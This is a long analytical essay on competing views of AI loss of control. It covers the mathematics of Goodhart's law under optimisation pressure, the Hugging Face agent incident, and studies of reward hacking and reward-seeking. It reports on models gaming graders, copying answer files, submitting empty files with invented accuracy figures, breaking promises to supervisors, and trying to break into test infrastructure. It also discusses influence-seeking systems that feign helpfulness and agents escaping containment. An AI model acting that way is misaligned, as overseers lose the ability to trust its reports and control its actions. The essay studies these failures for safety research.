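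On this view, the next few years should bring economic change gradual enough to take decades, slow adoption wherever errors have serious consequences, and a growing share of jobs that consist of specifying and supervising what AI does. Evidence against the view would include AI starting to beat good human teams at political forecasting, or firms rushing to hand it consequential tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor call the adoption rate a key metric to track. The Indian Express suggested in September 2026 that a strong claim of loss of control would need agents that pursue goals of their own, resist attempts to stop them, or repeatedly break through the controls meant to contain them.

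The third of these has arguably happened, since OpenAI's agents got past the restrictions around their package server more than once, though whether that counts depends on how serious the restrictions were.

Narayanan and Kapoor responded to the incidents in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026). They conceded that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, had underestimated how quickly capability could grow in particular areas such as hacking, and had paid too little attention to risks that arise while developers are still building and testing a model.

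That last concession matters most for their argument. Premise 2 relies on testing to prevent the deployment of systems that misbehave, but OpenAI's agents caused damage during the test itself. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) had noticed a related gap in their May essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, where they observed that an attacker can cause harm with a technology before organisations adopt it. An agent that escapes a test can do the same.

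They still think the framework holds up. They say known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but controlling more capable agents will take research that nobody has done yet. They would put additional money into control before alignment and make companies liable for what their agents do. According to The Indian Express's summary of their position, the agents were still trying to complete tasks people had given them, humans could intervene, and there is little evidence so far that the agents have lasting goals of their own.

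Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the incidents support what they call the continuity hypothesis. The misbehaviour became public while agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces, so people have time to respond. This is a reasonable reading of the known cases, but those cases wouldn't include agents that hid their traces well. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves suggest a fairer test, whether the public anger leads companies to change what they do.

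### Erosion without a rogue

Suppose that companies do learn to contain individual agents. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, doubts that this would be enough. *What failure looks like*, his post from 2019, sets aside the picture of a malicious machine that takes its makers by surprise, and describes a world that slowly gets better at the wrong things. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the idea to whole economies and states. Combined, the two works give this argument:

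1. AI improves most quickly at goals that are easy to measure, and these are only proxies for what people want.
2. Firms and governments that replace people with AI gain an advantage, and those that refuse fall behind.
3. Economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and take part.
4. As that need shrinks, people lose leverage, including the leverage they would use to reverse the change.
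5. The economy, politics and culture influence one another, so a loss of influence in one tends to spread to the others.

Therefore people can lose control of their future permanently even if each AI system does what its owner asked.

Christiano explains premise 1 with pairs of goals. It is easier to persuade someone than to help them work out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime. Trial and error works on the easier goal in each pair because every attempt produces a score. AI can make far more attempts than people can, so the gap between the measurable goal and the real one widens. A police force that optimises for fewer complaints may suppress them. People will notice some of this and repair the proxies, as developers do now with flawed rewards. But as the system grows more complicated, people will hand the repairs to AI too, and that AI will also be optimising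 for a measurable goal.

This is Goodhart's law operating across a society. Competition supplies the optimisation pressure, so no single agent has to search very hard. If one firm won't use a profitable but harmful strategy, another will, and the market selects between firms much as best-of-n sampling selects between answers.

Kulveit and colleagues rely most on premise 3. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and labour has received about 60% of its output for over a century. People can buy coffee because other people grow, ship and brew it, and because most buyers earn money by doing something that others need. This mutual need steers the system without anybody trying, unlike voting and boycotts, which are deliberate. If AI does the work, money stops flowing mainly to workers, and what workers want matters less to producers. A government that depends on taxes from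 AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as already happens in some states that depend on oil revenue.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, having the state tax AI profits and share them out, would shift the problem to citizens' relationship with the state. People who live on state payments would lose their economic leverage over the government and give it leverage over them. They would then depend entirely on its goodwill, just as its reasons for treating them well grew weaker.

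In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano gave one reason people wouldn't just stop. Once they have delegated the world's work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, almost everyone who does anything in that world would oppose going back, if the AI systems count as "people". Kulveit and colleagues expect the resistance to start much earlier, with human owners and officials who profit from the change.

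Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, calls this kind of failure "multipolar" because many systems bring it about together. Christiano noted the resemblance when he posted a further story, which Longterm Wiki excerpts. In that story, the gap between a system's training objective and what it pursues is a surprisingly small problem, and things still go wrong. So even if Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong about their central premise, this outcome is no less likely.

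The two camps overlap, though. The second half of Christiano's 2019 post is about systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such systems would do well in training, since scoring well is a good way to gain influence, and they would look helpful until some crisis made it safe to stop. He thinks a slow decline could end in a sudden collapse of this kind. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't need that step, which makes it simpler.

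Neither work gives dates. The changes they suggest will come soon are mostly undramatic: firms dropping human review because it slows them down, officials relying on AI to draft and explain rules, and less investment in training people for jobs that AI may take. There may be real growth and rising incomes at the same time. Christiano expects well-informed people to disagree honestly about whether things are going well, and thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that they aren't.

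This makes the view hard to test, because prosperity is compatible with it. In May Kapoor and Narayanan cited the writer Derek Thompson's observation that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and even some jobs that had seemed vulnerable were adding workers. That is consistent with AI being a normal technology, but also with a gradual decline that is in its early stages or hasn't begun. Kulveit and colleagues suggest more informative measures, including labour's share of output, the share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. It would be strong evidence against the view if AI spread through the economy for years while people kept their share of income and could still easily overrule it, or if rivals agreed to hold back and then did so.

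*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they also assume, sometimes implicitly, that AI progress continues without interruption while human influence declines. If progress stalled while AI still needed people for much of the work, the mutual need in premise 3 would remain.

The attack on Hugging Face wasn't really the sort of event that Christiano and Kulveit have in mind, because those agents broke explicit rules and people noticed. But METR's investigation afterwards already depended on a model that had taken part in the attack. This closely fits Christiano's 2019 claim that once AI systems outgrow human understanding, the defences against bad ones must also be automated, and will then face the same pressures.

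Christiano also suggested that people may not act without a clear warning, and that if they are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one. By September, according to The Indian Express, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had all called for slower development. A lasting joint slowdown would seriously weaken premise 2. Kulveit and colleagues would instead predict that the companies make speeches and then carry on as before.

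*The Next Big Crisis Will Be Caused By An AI Agent*, an opinion piece NDTV Profit published in October, applies the idea to finance. It argues that the next crisis may come from thousands of agents that each work as designed but interact in ways nobody foresaw. People might then have the authority to intervene but be unable to use it. This failure would be quicker and more local than the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, and probably easier to recover from.

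### Where the views part

The choice between these views affects policy now because their remedies can conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor want many defenders to have powerful AI. They oppose rules that would keep it in a few hands, partly because concentrated power is one of their main worries. People who expect runaway by default think each additional group with a powerful model adds another chance for the first uncorrectable system to appear. Keeping AI in a few hands might reduce that risk, but it could speed up the loss of public influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that compromise will work, although some measures, such as more openness from AI companies, help whichever view is right.

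| Question | Runaway by default | Containable accidents | Erosion without a rogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does harder optimisation of a flawed goal do more harm? | Yes, and the harm has no natural limit once agents can resist correction | Usually the agent fails visibly first, and its owners shut it down | Yes, but slowly and across many institutions |
| Do agents pursue goals steadily? | More so as they become more capable | Little sign yet of lasting goals of their own; Sohl-Dickstein expects inconsistent failures | They needn't, because competition keeps up the pressure |
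| Do agents seek resources and power? | Yes, for almost any goal | People can limit what agents get | Mostly people hand it over; Christiano thinks some agents may also seek it |
| Do errors spread to other systems? | They may, but one capable system is enough for disaster | Cut-offs and rules for each sector can limit the spread | Yes, between the economy, politics and culture |
| Does AI progress speed itself up? | It may, which would leave less time to correct mistakes | Probably gradually, and effects on society lag behind | It doesn't have to, though faster progress makes things worse |
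| Can oversight keep pace? | Not once AI beats people at strategy | Yes, if companies invest in control | Only by relying on AI, which weakens it |
| Can design limit optimisation? | Not reliably with current training methods | Limits on access matter more than the agent's goals | It helps with single agents but not with the competition between their owners |
| What should people do first? | Slow or stop work towards superintelligence | Improve control, make companies liable and strengthen defences | Measure human influence and coordinate to protect it |

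## Does harder optimisation of a flawed goal do more harm?

When an agent selects harder for a high score on a flawed proxy goal, the results can keep improving indefinitely, stop improving, or get worse, depending mostly on what the proxy's errors look like. People who expect runaway by default think the harm keeps growing as the agent searches harder, while people who expect containable accidents think the agent will usually fail in some obvious way first. The mathematics of selection doesn't support either view as a general rule.

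To see why, write a candidate's proxy score as

U = V + X

where V is its true value, the thing people want, and X is the error in the score. A candidate can be an answer, a plan or a whole trained network. The selection process has access only to U. A candidate can get a very high U by being very good, by having a very large error, or by some of each, and what matters is which of these becomes the likeliest explanation as the bar rises.

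### Light and heavy tails

Suppose V and X are independent, so a candidate's true value gives no information about its error. The outcome then depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly values become rarer as they get more extreme. Adult height has a light tail, so if two strangers' heights add up to four metres, both are probably very tall. Income has a heavy tail, so if two strangers earned $20 million between them last year, one of them probably earned nearly all of it. Formally, a distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve.

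Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove what this means for candidates whose score exceeds a threshold t:

- With light-tailed error, harder selection keeps working. If P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows, and V has a finite average and no upper limit, then the average V of the selected candidates grows without limit.
- With heavy-tailed error, the gain vanishes. If X is "subexponential" (a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed), and V's tail is so much lighter that t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero for some p > 1, then the average V of the selected candidates falls back to what it would have been with no selection at all.

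"Catastrophic Goodhart", their name for the vanished gain, is a little too strong. The selected candidates have enormous scores and are no better on average than candidates picked at random, but they are no worse either.

Heavy tails can also make a common safeguard ineffective. When developers train a language model to score well on a reward model, they often penalise KL divergence from the original model, hoping to keep outputs where the scores are reliable. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the original model's scores have a heavy tail, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score with arbitrarily small KL divergence. To construct it, they take all outputs that score above some huge t and raise their total probability to c/t. This adds about c to the average score. The KL divergence is at most roughly (c/t) · log(1/P(U > t)), which approaches zero as t increases because, with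 a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t. The resulting model behaves almost exactly like the original, but very occasionally produces an output with an extremely high score. The result holds even if V and X are not independent.

Real reward models may not have heavy tails. The same researchers ran two open reward models on tens of thousands of texts, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. But they could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and agents will also pursue proxies other than reward models. Financial returns, for example, are an obvious target for a trading agent, and they are heavy-tailed.

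El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also assume for most of their results that the errors are independent of the true value, but they track how V, the average true value of the selected candidates, changes as selection gets stronger, not only where it ends up. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further selection is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm. When the true value always lies between 0 and 1, exponentially distributed errors produce the weak form, in which V rises and then levels off. Errors that follow a power law, which has a much heavier tail, produce the strong form, in which V rises, peaks and then falls back to the average of unselected candidates.

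The fall looks odd, because independence seems to rule out any link between high scores and low value. But a worse candidate needs a larger error to clear the bar, and under a power law larger errors tend to overshoot by more. If the chance of an error of size x falls off as x^−β, a candidate of value v that clears a high bar m has an expected score of

m + (m − v)/(β − 2)

which is higher when v is lower. Among the candidates that clear the bar, the worse ones therefore tend to come out on top.

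How soon the trouble starts depends on the correlation ρ between the proxy and the true value. For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb is to select no more harshly than the top √(1/ρ² − 1) of candidates. A correlation of 0.99 sounds excellent, but it allows only the top 14%, and picking out the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. With normally distributed errors, a proxy with the same 0.99 correlation stays informative down to roughly the top one in 50 billion. A proxy's record among ordinary candidates is therefore a poor guide to how much pressure it can take. (This is one argument for designs such as quantilizers, which pick at random from a top slice and don't insist on the very best.)

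### When value and error are linked

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate it. They also show that the obvious ways of weakening it fail. Let V be a standard normal variable. Let the error be normal with variance 4 for mediocre candidates, those with V between −1 and 1, and zero for everyone else. This proxy is right on average at every level of V, and nothing about it is heavy-tailed. Yet as the bar rises, the average V of the selected candidates levels off at 1 instead of growing without limit, because only mediocre candidates have errors large enough to reach a very high score. (The paper gives the limit as zero, but candidates with V close to 1 need the smallest errors to clear the bar, so they come to dominate.)

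Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption and work out two cases. In one, V and X are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. The average V above a high bar m is then about

m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

As long as V varies more than the error does, the multiplier is positive, and V keeps rising with the bar even as U becomes a poorer guide to differences among the top candidates. They call this the benign form. In their other case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when V is close to zero, its lowest possible value. Selection then drives V towards zero, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter, so a lighter tail isn't always safer once V and X are linked.

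The two papers define "strong" differently. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) reserve it for cases where V falls towards its minimum, so a case where V rises, peaks and falls back to average is weak by their definition but strong by the 2024 one.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a proxy under which V falls without limit, even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of V. They do this by giving the worst candidates the heaviest error tails. This is about as close as the mathematics comes to supporting the runaway-by-default view, but it proves only that such proxies can exist, and doesn't show that anybody uses one. The obvious worry is an agent that could take over its own grader, because doing so would be harmful and would let it get almost any score.

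They also simulate a more familiar case, in which an algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what they have already seen. The designers' measure of the user's satisfaction underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. But the version with the highest measured score had a true score of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version.

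### A worked example

Let V and X be independent standard normals again, and keep the one with the highest U out of n candidates. Because V and X have the same variance, half of the winner's score is true value on average. With 10,000 candidates, the expected top score is about 5.4, so the winner's expected V is about 2.7.

Now suppose that one candidate in 1,000 has a flaw that adds 100 to its score. About ten of the 10,000 will have it, and the highest scorer will almost always be one of those ten. The expected V therefore drops to about 1.1, the same as best-of-10 without the flaw. If the flaw also lowers V by 5, the expected V is about −3.9, far worse than for a candidate picked at random.

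The expected V at different levels of pressure is as follows:

| Candidates | No flaw | Flaw adds 100 to the score | Flaw also costs 5 units of V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.0 | −2.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.1 | −3.9 |

In the last column, V improves slightly between 10 and 100 candidates and then collapses. Anyone who tested this proxy with up to 100 candidates would have concluded that it worked.

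The example also shows that a theorem about the limit can guarantee little in practice. Because the flaw adds a fixed amount, the error is light-tailed, so V must eventually start rising again. With ten million candidates, about 10,000 have the flaw, and if the flaw is otherwise harmless, the best of them brings V back to 2.7. But if the flaw lowers V by 5 units, V doesn't get back to zero until there are nearly a quadrillion candidates.

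RL can do more harm than this because it changes the model that generates the candidates as well as choosing among them. After training has rewarded the flaw a few times, far more than one candidate in 1,000 will have it.

### The results of 2022

The rise and fall of V is now most familiar from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's 2022 experiments with reward models. They found that the change in true score followed d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for RL, where d is the square root of the KL divergence. α reflects how useful the proxy is at first, and β reflects how quickly its errors offset that benefit. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Larger proxy models gave higher peaks.

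Kwa and colleagues find these curves slightly puzzling, because V shouldn't have fallen at all if the reward models' errors were light-tailed and independent of the true value. They suspect that the errors weren't independent, since answers with large errors may tend to have features that people dislike. The errors of OpenAI's reward models might also have had heavier tails than those of the open models.

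In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained RL agents on flawed proxy rewards in simulations such as traffic control. They varied the agents' capability, for example by changing the size of their networks. More capable agents often got a higher proxy reward but a lower true one, and the change was sometimes sudden. In one traffic task, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded average speed. Small networks drove sensibly, but past a certain size, the network learned to hold cars back on the slip road so that those already on the motorway could keep moving fast.

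These agents were tiny by present standards, and each learned from scratch on the flawed reward. A bigger network was better at finding ways to raise that particular score, so capability and optimisation pressure rose together. Today's models already have considerable general ability before anyone gives them a particular flawed test, so capability and optimisation pressure can vary separately.

### More capable models

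The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for cheating in its own hacking tests, in which a model must find a string hidden in a simulated environment. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts a run as cheating if the model tries to reach the goal through an action that is out of scope or against the rules. An automated monitor checked the reasoning and actions in each run. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

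AISI saw no clear trend with capability, and concluded that the details of a model's training matter a lot. That is plausible, but five models from two companies provide little evidence. A rate of 14.1% from 475 runs has a margin of error of about three percentage points. If the other models had a similar number of runs, the three from OpenAI may have the same underlying rate.

The rates are also minimums, because the monitor may have missed some cases. The models' answers and written reasoning were little help in finding them. When AISI asked the models about their behaviour, they described their cheating as wrong less than half of the time. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 left no written reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases.

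A count of attempts also doesn't reflect how much damage each one could do. One model, working on a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but it might have succeeded against weaker defences. It counts as one run in the statistics, the same as a run in which a model looked up an answer online.

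On another measure, stronger models do better. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming jobs, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each feature on its own. A second, hidden set combined the same features as a real user would. The pass rate on the visible tests serves as U, the pass rate on the hidden tests stands in for V, and the gap between them is X. The agents generally passed nearly all the visible tests by the end. Stronger models had a smaller gap, though even the strongest had one.

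However, the gap reflects both cheating and ordinary bad programming. Agents rarely set out to exploit the tests, and much more often wrote features that worked separately but failed together. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the part that grouped records couldn't handle columns from a table that another part had joined. A stronger programmer makes fewer such mistakes. The result is good evidence that capability raises V, but weaker evidence that capable models are less inclined to cheat.

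*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) records success and exploits separately. It gave 13 models, all released in 2024 or 2025, multi-step jobs in data processing, log analysis and similar work, with easy shortcuts available. In one job, the model had to extract certain records from a 50-megabyte log, which took about eight steps if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 found a folder of the grader's files and copied the answers in two steps. Overall, o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about equally often, in 87.9% and 88.5% of cases. But o3 used an exploit in 11.8% of cases and Opus 4.5 in none, so a model's capability was a poor guide to whether it cheated.

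Difficulty had a more consistent effect. Thaman also built harder versions of the jobs, which had the same shortcuts but took more work to complete honestly. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. The exploit rate rose in all 13 models, including from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.2% for Opus 4.5. An increase as small as Opus 4.5's could be chance in a single model, but a rise in all 13 is hard to dismiss as chance. Length had a similar effect in SpecBench, where the gap in the worst tenth of runs grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. However, program size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

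A model's incentive to cheat, then, seems to depend on how capable it is relative to its task. On a fixed test, a better model can succeed honestly more easily, so it has less to gain from cheating. But people tend to give better models harder tasks. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face had mostly been discussing problems that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

### More training and more search

Results are more consistent across studies that increase the optimisation pressure. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base. V3, which was trained after that mainly by imitating examples, used exploits in 0.6% of cases. R1-Zero, which was trained with RL directly from the base model, used them in 13.9%. The difference was similar in all four families of tasks. In one run, R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small prediction model. It read the script that would check its submission, found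 that the script never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures.

The two models differ in all the training that followed the base model, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of RL. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes a more direct test, which trained language models with RL in four games with deliberate loopholes. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

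RL may also change a model's goals. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied reward-seeking, the tendency to act on beliefs about what the grader rewards. A shorter account by the same group, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), distinguishes this from reward hacking. A model can hack rewards by skipping difficult tests out of habit, with no notion of a grader, while a reward-seeker can behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour. A reward-seeker therefore looks the same as a model that shares its developers' aims whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

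So the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, set what the grader rewarded against what OpenAI's leadership wanted. They trained two copies of each model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and the leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these were reversed. Each copy then faced a task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The researchers tested an early and a late checkpoint (a saved copy of a model partway through training) from the RL run behind o3, before any safety training.

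| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was the more honest of the two when it believed that the grader wanted honesty. More RL had made the model's honesty depend on who was grading, rather than making it less honest in general. Later checkpoints also sided more with the grader against users and developers on trivial matters of coding style, such as which kind of loop to write. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, the model's choice changed much less over the run. These results come from one run of a 2025 model, and the strength of the trend varied from test to test.

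In the worked example, a model that pursues the score itself will search for X, so the flaw no longer has to turn up by chance in one of 1,000 candidates.

RL might favour working out what the grader wants because this strategy can pay off in every training environment, whereas a trick such as editing one particular test file pays off in only one. Suppose a run makes 10,000 updates spread over 100 environments. It can reinforce each local trick about 100 times and the general strategy up to 10,000 times. If the same run covers 1,000 environments, it can reinforce each trick only about ten times, but the general strategy still up to 10,000 times.

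Teun van der Weij and colleagues want to test arguments of this kind with measurements. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. *Physics of RL*, a blog post, uses a toy model to explore the hypothesis that more diverse RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, reward-seeking can take over even if it is made rarer at the start, provided the training is varied enough.

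If this is right, it is a problem for developers, because they usually correct a model that has learned narrow tricks by making its training more varied. The o3 result fits the hypothesis but doesn't test it, since it compared different amounts of training rather than narrow and varied training.

Anthropic has tried something closer to a controlled experiment than the trend in probing that OpenAI found in its own training. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The resulting model, "Hacker Opus", cheated freely on graded tasks and hacked in a simulation of the conditions that led to the Hugging Face attack. On tasks unrelated to hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, refusing to help with a terrorist plot or to escape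 to the open internet. But it would do such things if the prompt announced a grade and a grader was clearly visible.

This is better evidence that flawed rewards cause cheating than the OpenAI trend is. It also suggests that the cheating spreads to anything that looks like a graded task, but not to the model's behaviour as a whole. That is reassuring for ordinary use, but less so for agents that mostly do scored tasks.

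Optimisation pressure can also rise after training. In SpecBench, a search program repeatedly prompted the agent for new versions of its code and used the visible test score to select which to build on. Zhao and colleagues found that more steps didn't reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test scores, and that the worst gaps often grew. One search for a C compiler produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The same search produced a 2,900-line table that matched the test programs to stored answers and printed them. The search program selected the table over the compiler because it passed 97% of the visible tests, although it passed none of the hidden ones.

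Showing the agent more of the tests did not reliably narrow the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database job but rose by 25 points on the C compiler.

### How far the distinction goes

Most of these results are consistent if capability is considered separately from optimisation pressure. A more capable model can solve tasks honestly with less difficulty, so cheating on a given test tends to stay steady or fall. Stronger pressure favours whatever raises the score, and cheating is often the easiest way to do that. The AISI and SpecBench comparisons between models mainly vary capability, while the DeepSeek pair, the o3 checkpoints and the longer searches mainly vary pressure.

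RL also raises capability, so the late o3 checkpoint was presumably more capable as well as more heavily trained. Højmark and colleagues expect models that understand their situation better to discover reward-seeking more readily, even with no extra RL. Part of the rise from 16 points to 78 could therefore come from capability. Properly separating the effects of capability and RL would require comparing models of different ability that had the same amount of RL on the same flawed tasks.

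The amount of optimisation pressure doesn't fully explain exploit use either. Claude Opus 4.5 was also trained with RL, yet it used no exploits on the standard tasks. Thaman attributes this to a broader training process in which RL was one of several components. What a grader rewards seems to matter at least as much as how long training lasts, which agrees with AISI's interpretation of its own results.

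How much error a model can exploit also depends on how people build the test. When Thaman protected the grading files, restricted access to other files and checked each step, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models still succeeded about as often. This strongly supports the view that engineers can contain the problem, at least with models of that generation. Thaman expects such measures to help less as models get better at finding subtler exploits.

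None of these studies measures harm directly. An exploit rate shows how often X wins but not how far V falls when it does. In the worked example, a flawed candidate wins just as often whether the flaw lowers V by 0, 5 or 50 units. The flat trend in AISI's results is therefore compatible with the institute's own warning that more capable models could cheat no more often than today's and still do much more damage.

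## Do agents pursue goals steadily or fail at random?

The harm from an exploit depends partly on whether the agent keeps erring in the same direction, as runaway optimisation requires. Suppose an agent strays by one unit at every step of a long task. After 10,000 steps, it will be about 100 units off course if each deviation goes in a random direction, because most of them cancel out, but 10,000 units off if they all go the same way.

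Coherence is the degree to which a system's behaviour, including its failures, serves one consistent goal. People who expect runaway optimisation by default think coherence grows with capability, while Sohl-Dickstein suspects the opposite. The experiments don't settle the question, partly because they measure different things. An agent can fail differently on every attempt at a task and still persistently pursue a single outcome within each attempt.

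### The "Hot Mess" experiments

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, compared repeated attempts. They gave models the same questions many times and split the resulting error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. The main measure, error-incoherence, is variance's share of the total error. It runs from 0, where the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, where its mistakes have no consistent direction. Each model stayed fixed, so the scatter came from chance in how it generated answers and, on some tests, from varying the example questions in the prompt. In textbooks, the scatter usually comes from training a model several times.

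The coding tasks give the simplest illustration. A program passes or fails each of several tests, and the target is to pass them all. If an agent passes a test with probability p, that test adds 1 − p to the error, (1 − p)² to the squared bias and p(1 − p) to the variance. Suppose three agents each attempt a job with four tests many times. Averaged over the tests, the figures are:

| Agent | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
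|---|---|---|---|---|
| A always passes three tests and always fails the fourth | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| B passes each test in 75% of attempts | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.75 |
| C passes each test in 99% of attempts | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

A and B make the same number of errors, but only A's errors are predictable. C is nearly always right but has the highest error-incoherence of the three.

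Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open-weight models in the summer of 2025. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real open-source software (SWE-bench), and questions about a model's attitude to things like being disconnected. They collected at least 30 samples per question. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they used ten different sets of examples in the prompt and collected three answers with each set.

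In every setting, the errors became less consistent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. On a question about being disconnected, which was one of the most variable, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers in almost every sample. Hägele and colleagues take this as evidence for Sohl-Dickstein's view that AI failures will look like industrial accidents. Their blog post gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

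The results on model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as inconsistent as those of smaller models or more so, though this trend is noisy. The researchers also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. In larger networks, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

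The paper also reports an older survey by Sohl-Dickstein in which people ranked 60 AI models, animals, famous people and organisations. One group ranked them by intelligence and a separate group by coherence, and those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But only eleven people did the ranking, and their opinions are weak evidence about how AI behaves.

Critics complained that the abstract emphasises the cases in which larger models were less consistent, when they were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the size comparisons. The researchers reply that this depends on how much weight each experiment gets, and that the evidence for the trend with reasoning length is much stronger. That seems fair, so the paper supports a claim about long tasks much better than one about more capable models.

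### Objections to the measure

Much of the criticism concerned the word "incoherence". A broken program that always prints the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent by this measure. A poker player who bluffs at random, which is often the best strategy, can count as incoherent. Agent C in the table has the same problem. Hägele and colleagues have since reworded their blog post to clarify that they are describing what a model's errors consist of, not how many it makes or how well it pursues a goal when it succeeds.

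A more important problem for runaway optimisation is that an agent can have high error-incoherence and still pursue a goal steadily once it has gone wrong. Suppose an agent breaks into another company's servers in one attempt out of ten. If the target is "no break-in", the error is 0.1 and the variance is 0.09, so the error-incoherence is 90%. That figure reflects how much the outcome varies between attempts. In the one attempt where it breaks in, the agent may still keep at it for days, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

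Question difficulty could also explain the main trend. Models reason for longer on harder questions, and they make more mistakes on them. There is no obvious reason for a wrong goal to show up more often just because a question is hard, so the share of error that comes from plain mistakes would rise with length anyway. (On the coding tasks, difficulty may push the other way, because a test that an agent never passes counts as a perfectly consistent failure.)

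The paper partly addresses this by splitting the answers to each question at the median amount of reasoning. The answers with more reasoning were much less consistent, but right about as often. The same was true of coding attempts that took more actions than usual. Since both halves cover the same questions, differences in difficulty between questions can't explain the gap.

It still doesn't follow that long reasoning causes the inconsistency. For many questions, a short argument can make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a long argument can make any of them look plausible, so the pattern may come from the questions rather than the models. Also, when the paper's experimenters raised the models' reasoning budgets, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. It should have risen if longer reasoning caused the inconsistency. Perhaps an unusually long chain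 of reasoning is mostly a sign that the model has lost track of the problem.

Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers, and they don't think any of the training objectives behind them was meaningfully flawed. They acknowledge this as a limit of their work, and it is the biggest one for the question here. They worry that where the objective is flawed, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models get better at everything else. The boat race is a pure case of this, because the trained boat circled the lagoon in game after game, so its error-incoherence would have been close to zero. The paper is therefore some evidence against the fear that training instils goals nobody chose, but it doesn't reduce the concern about reward hacking, which the researchers think deserves relatively more attention as a result.

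### Runaways within a single run

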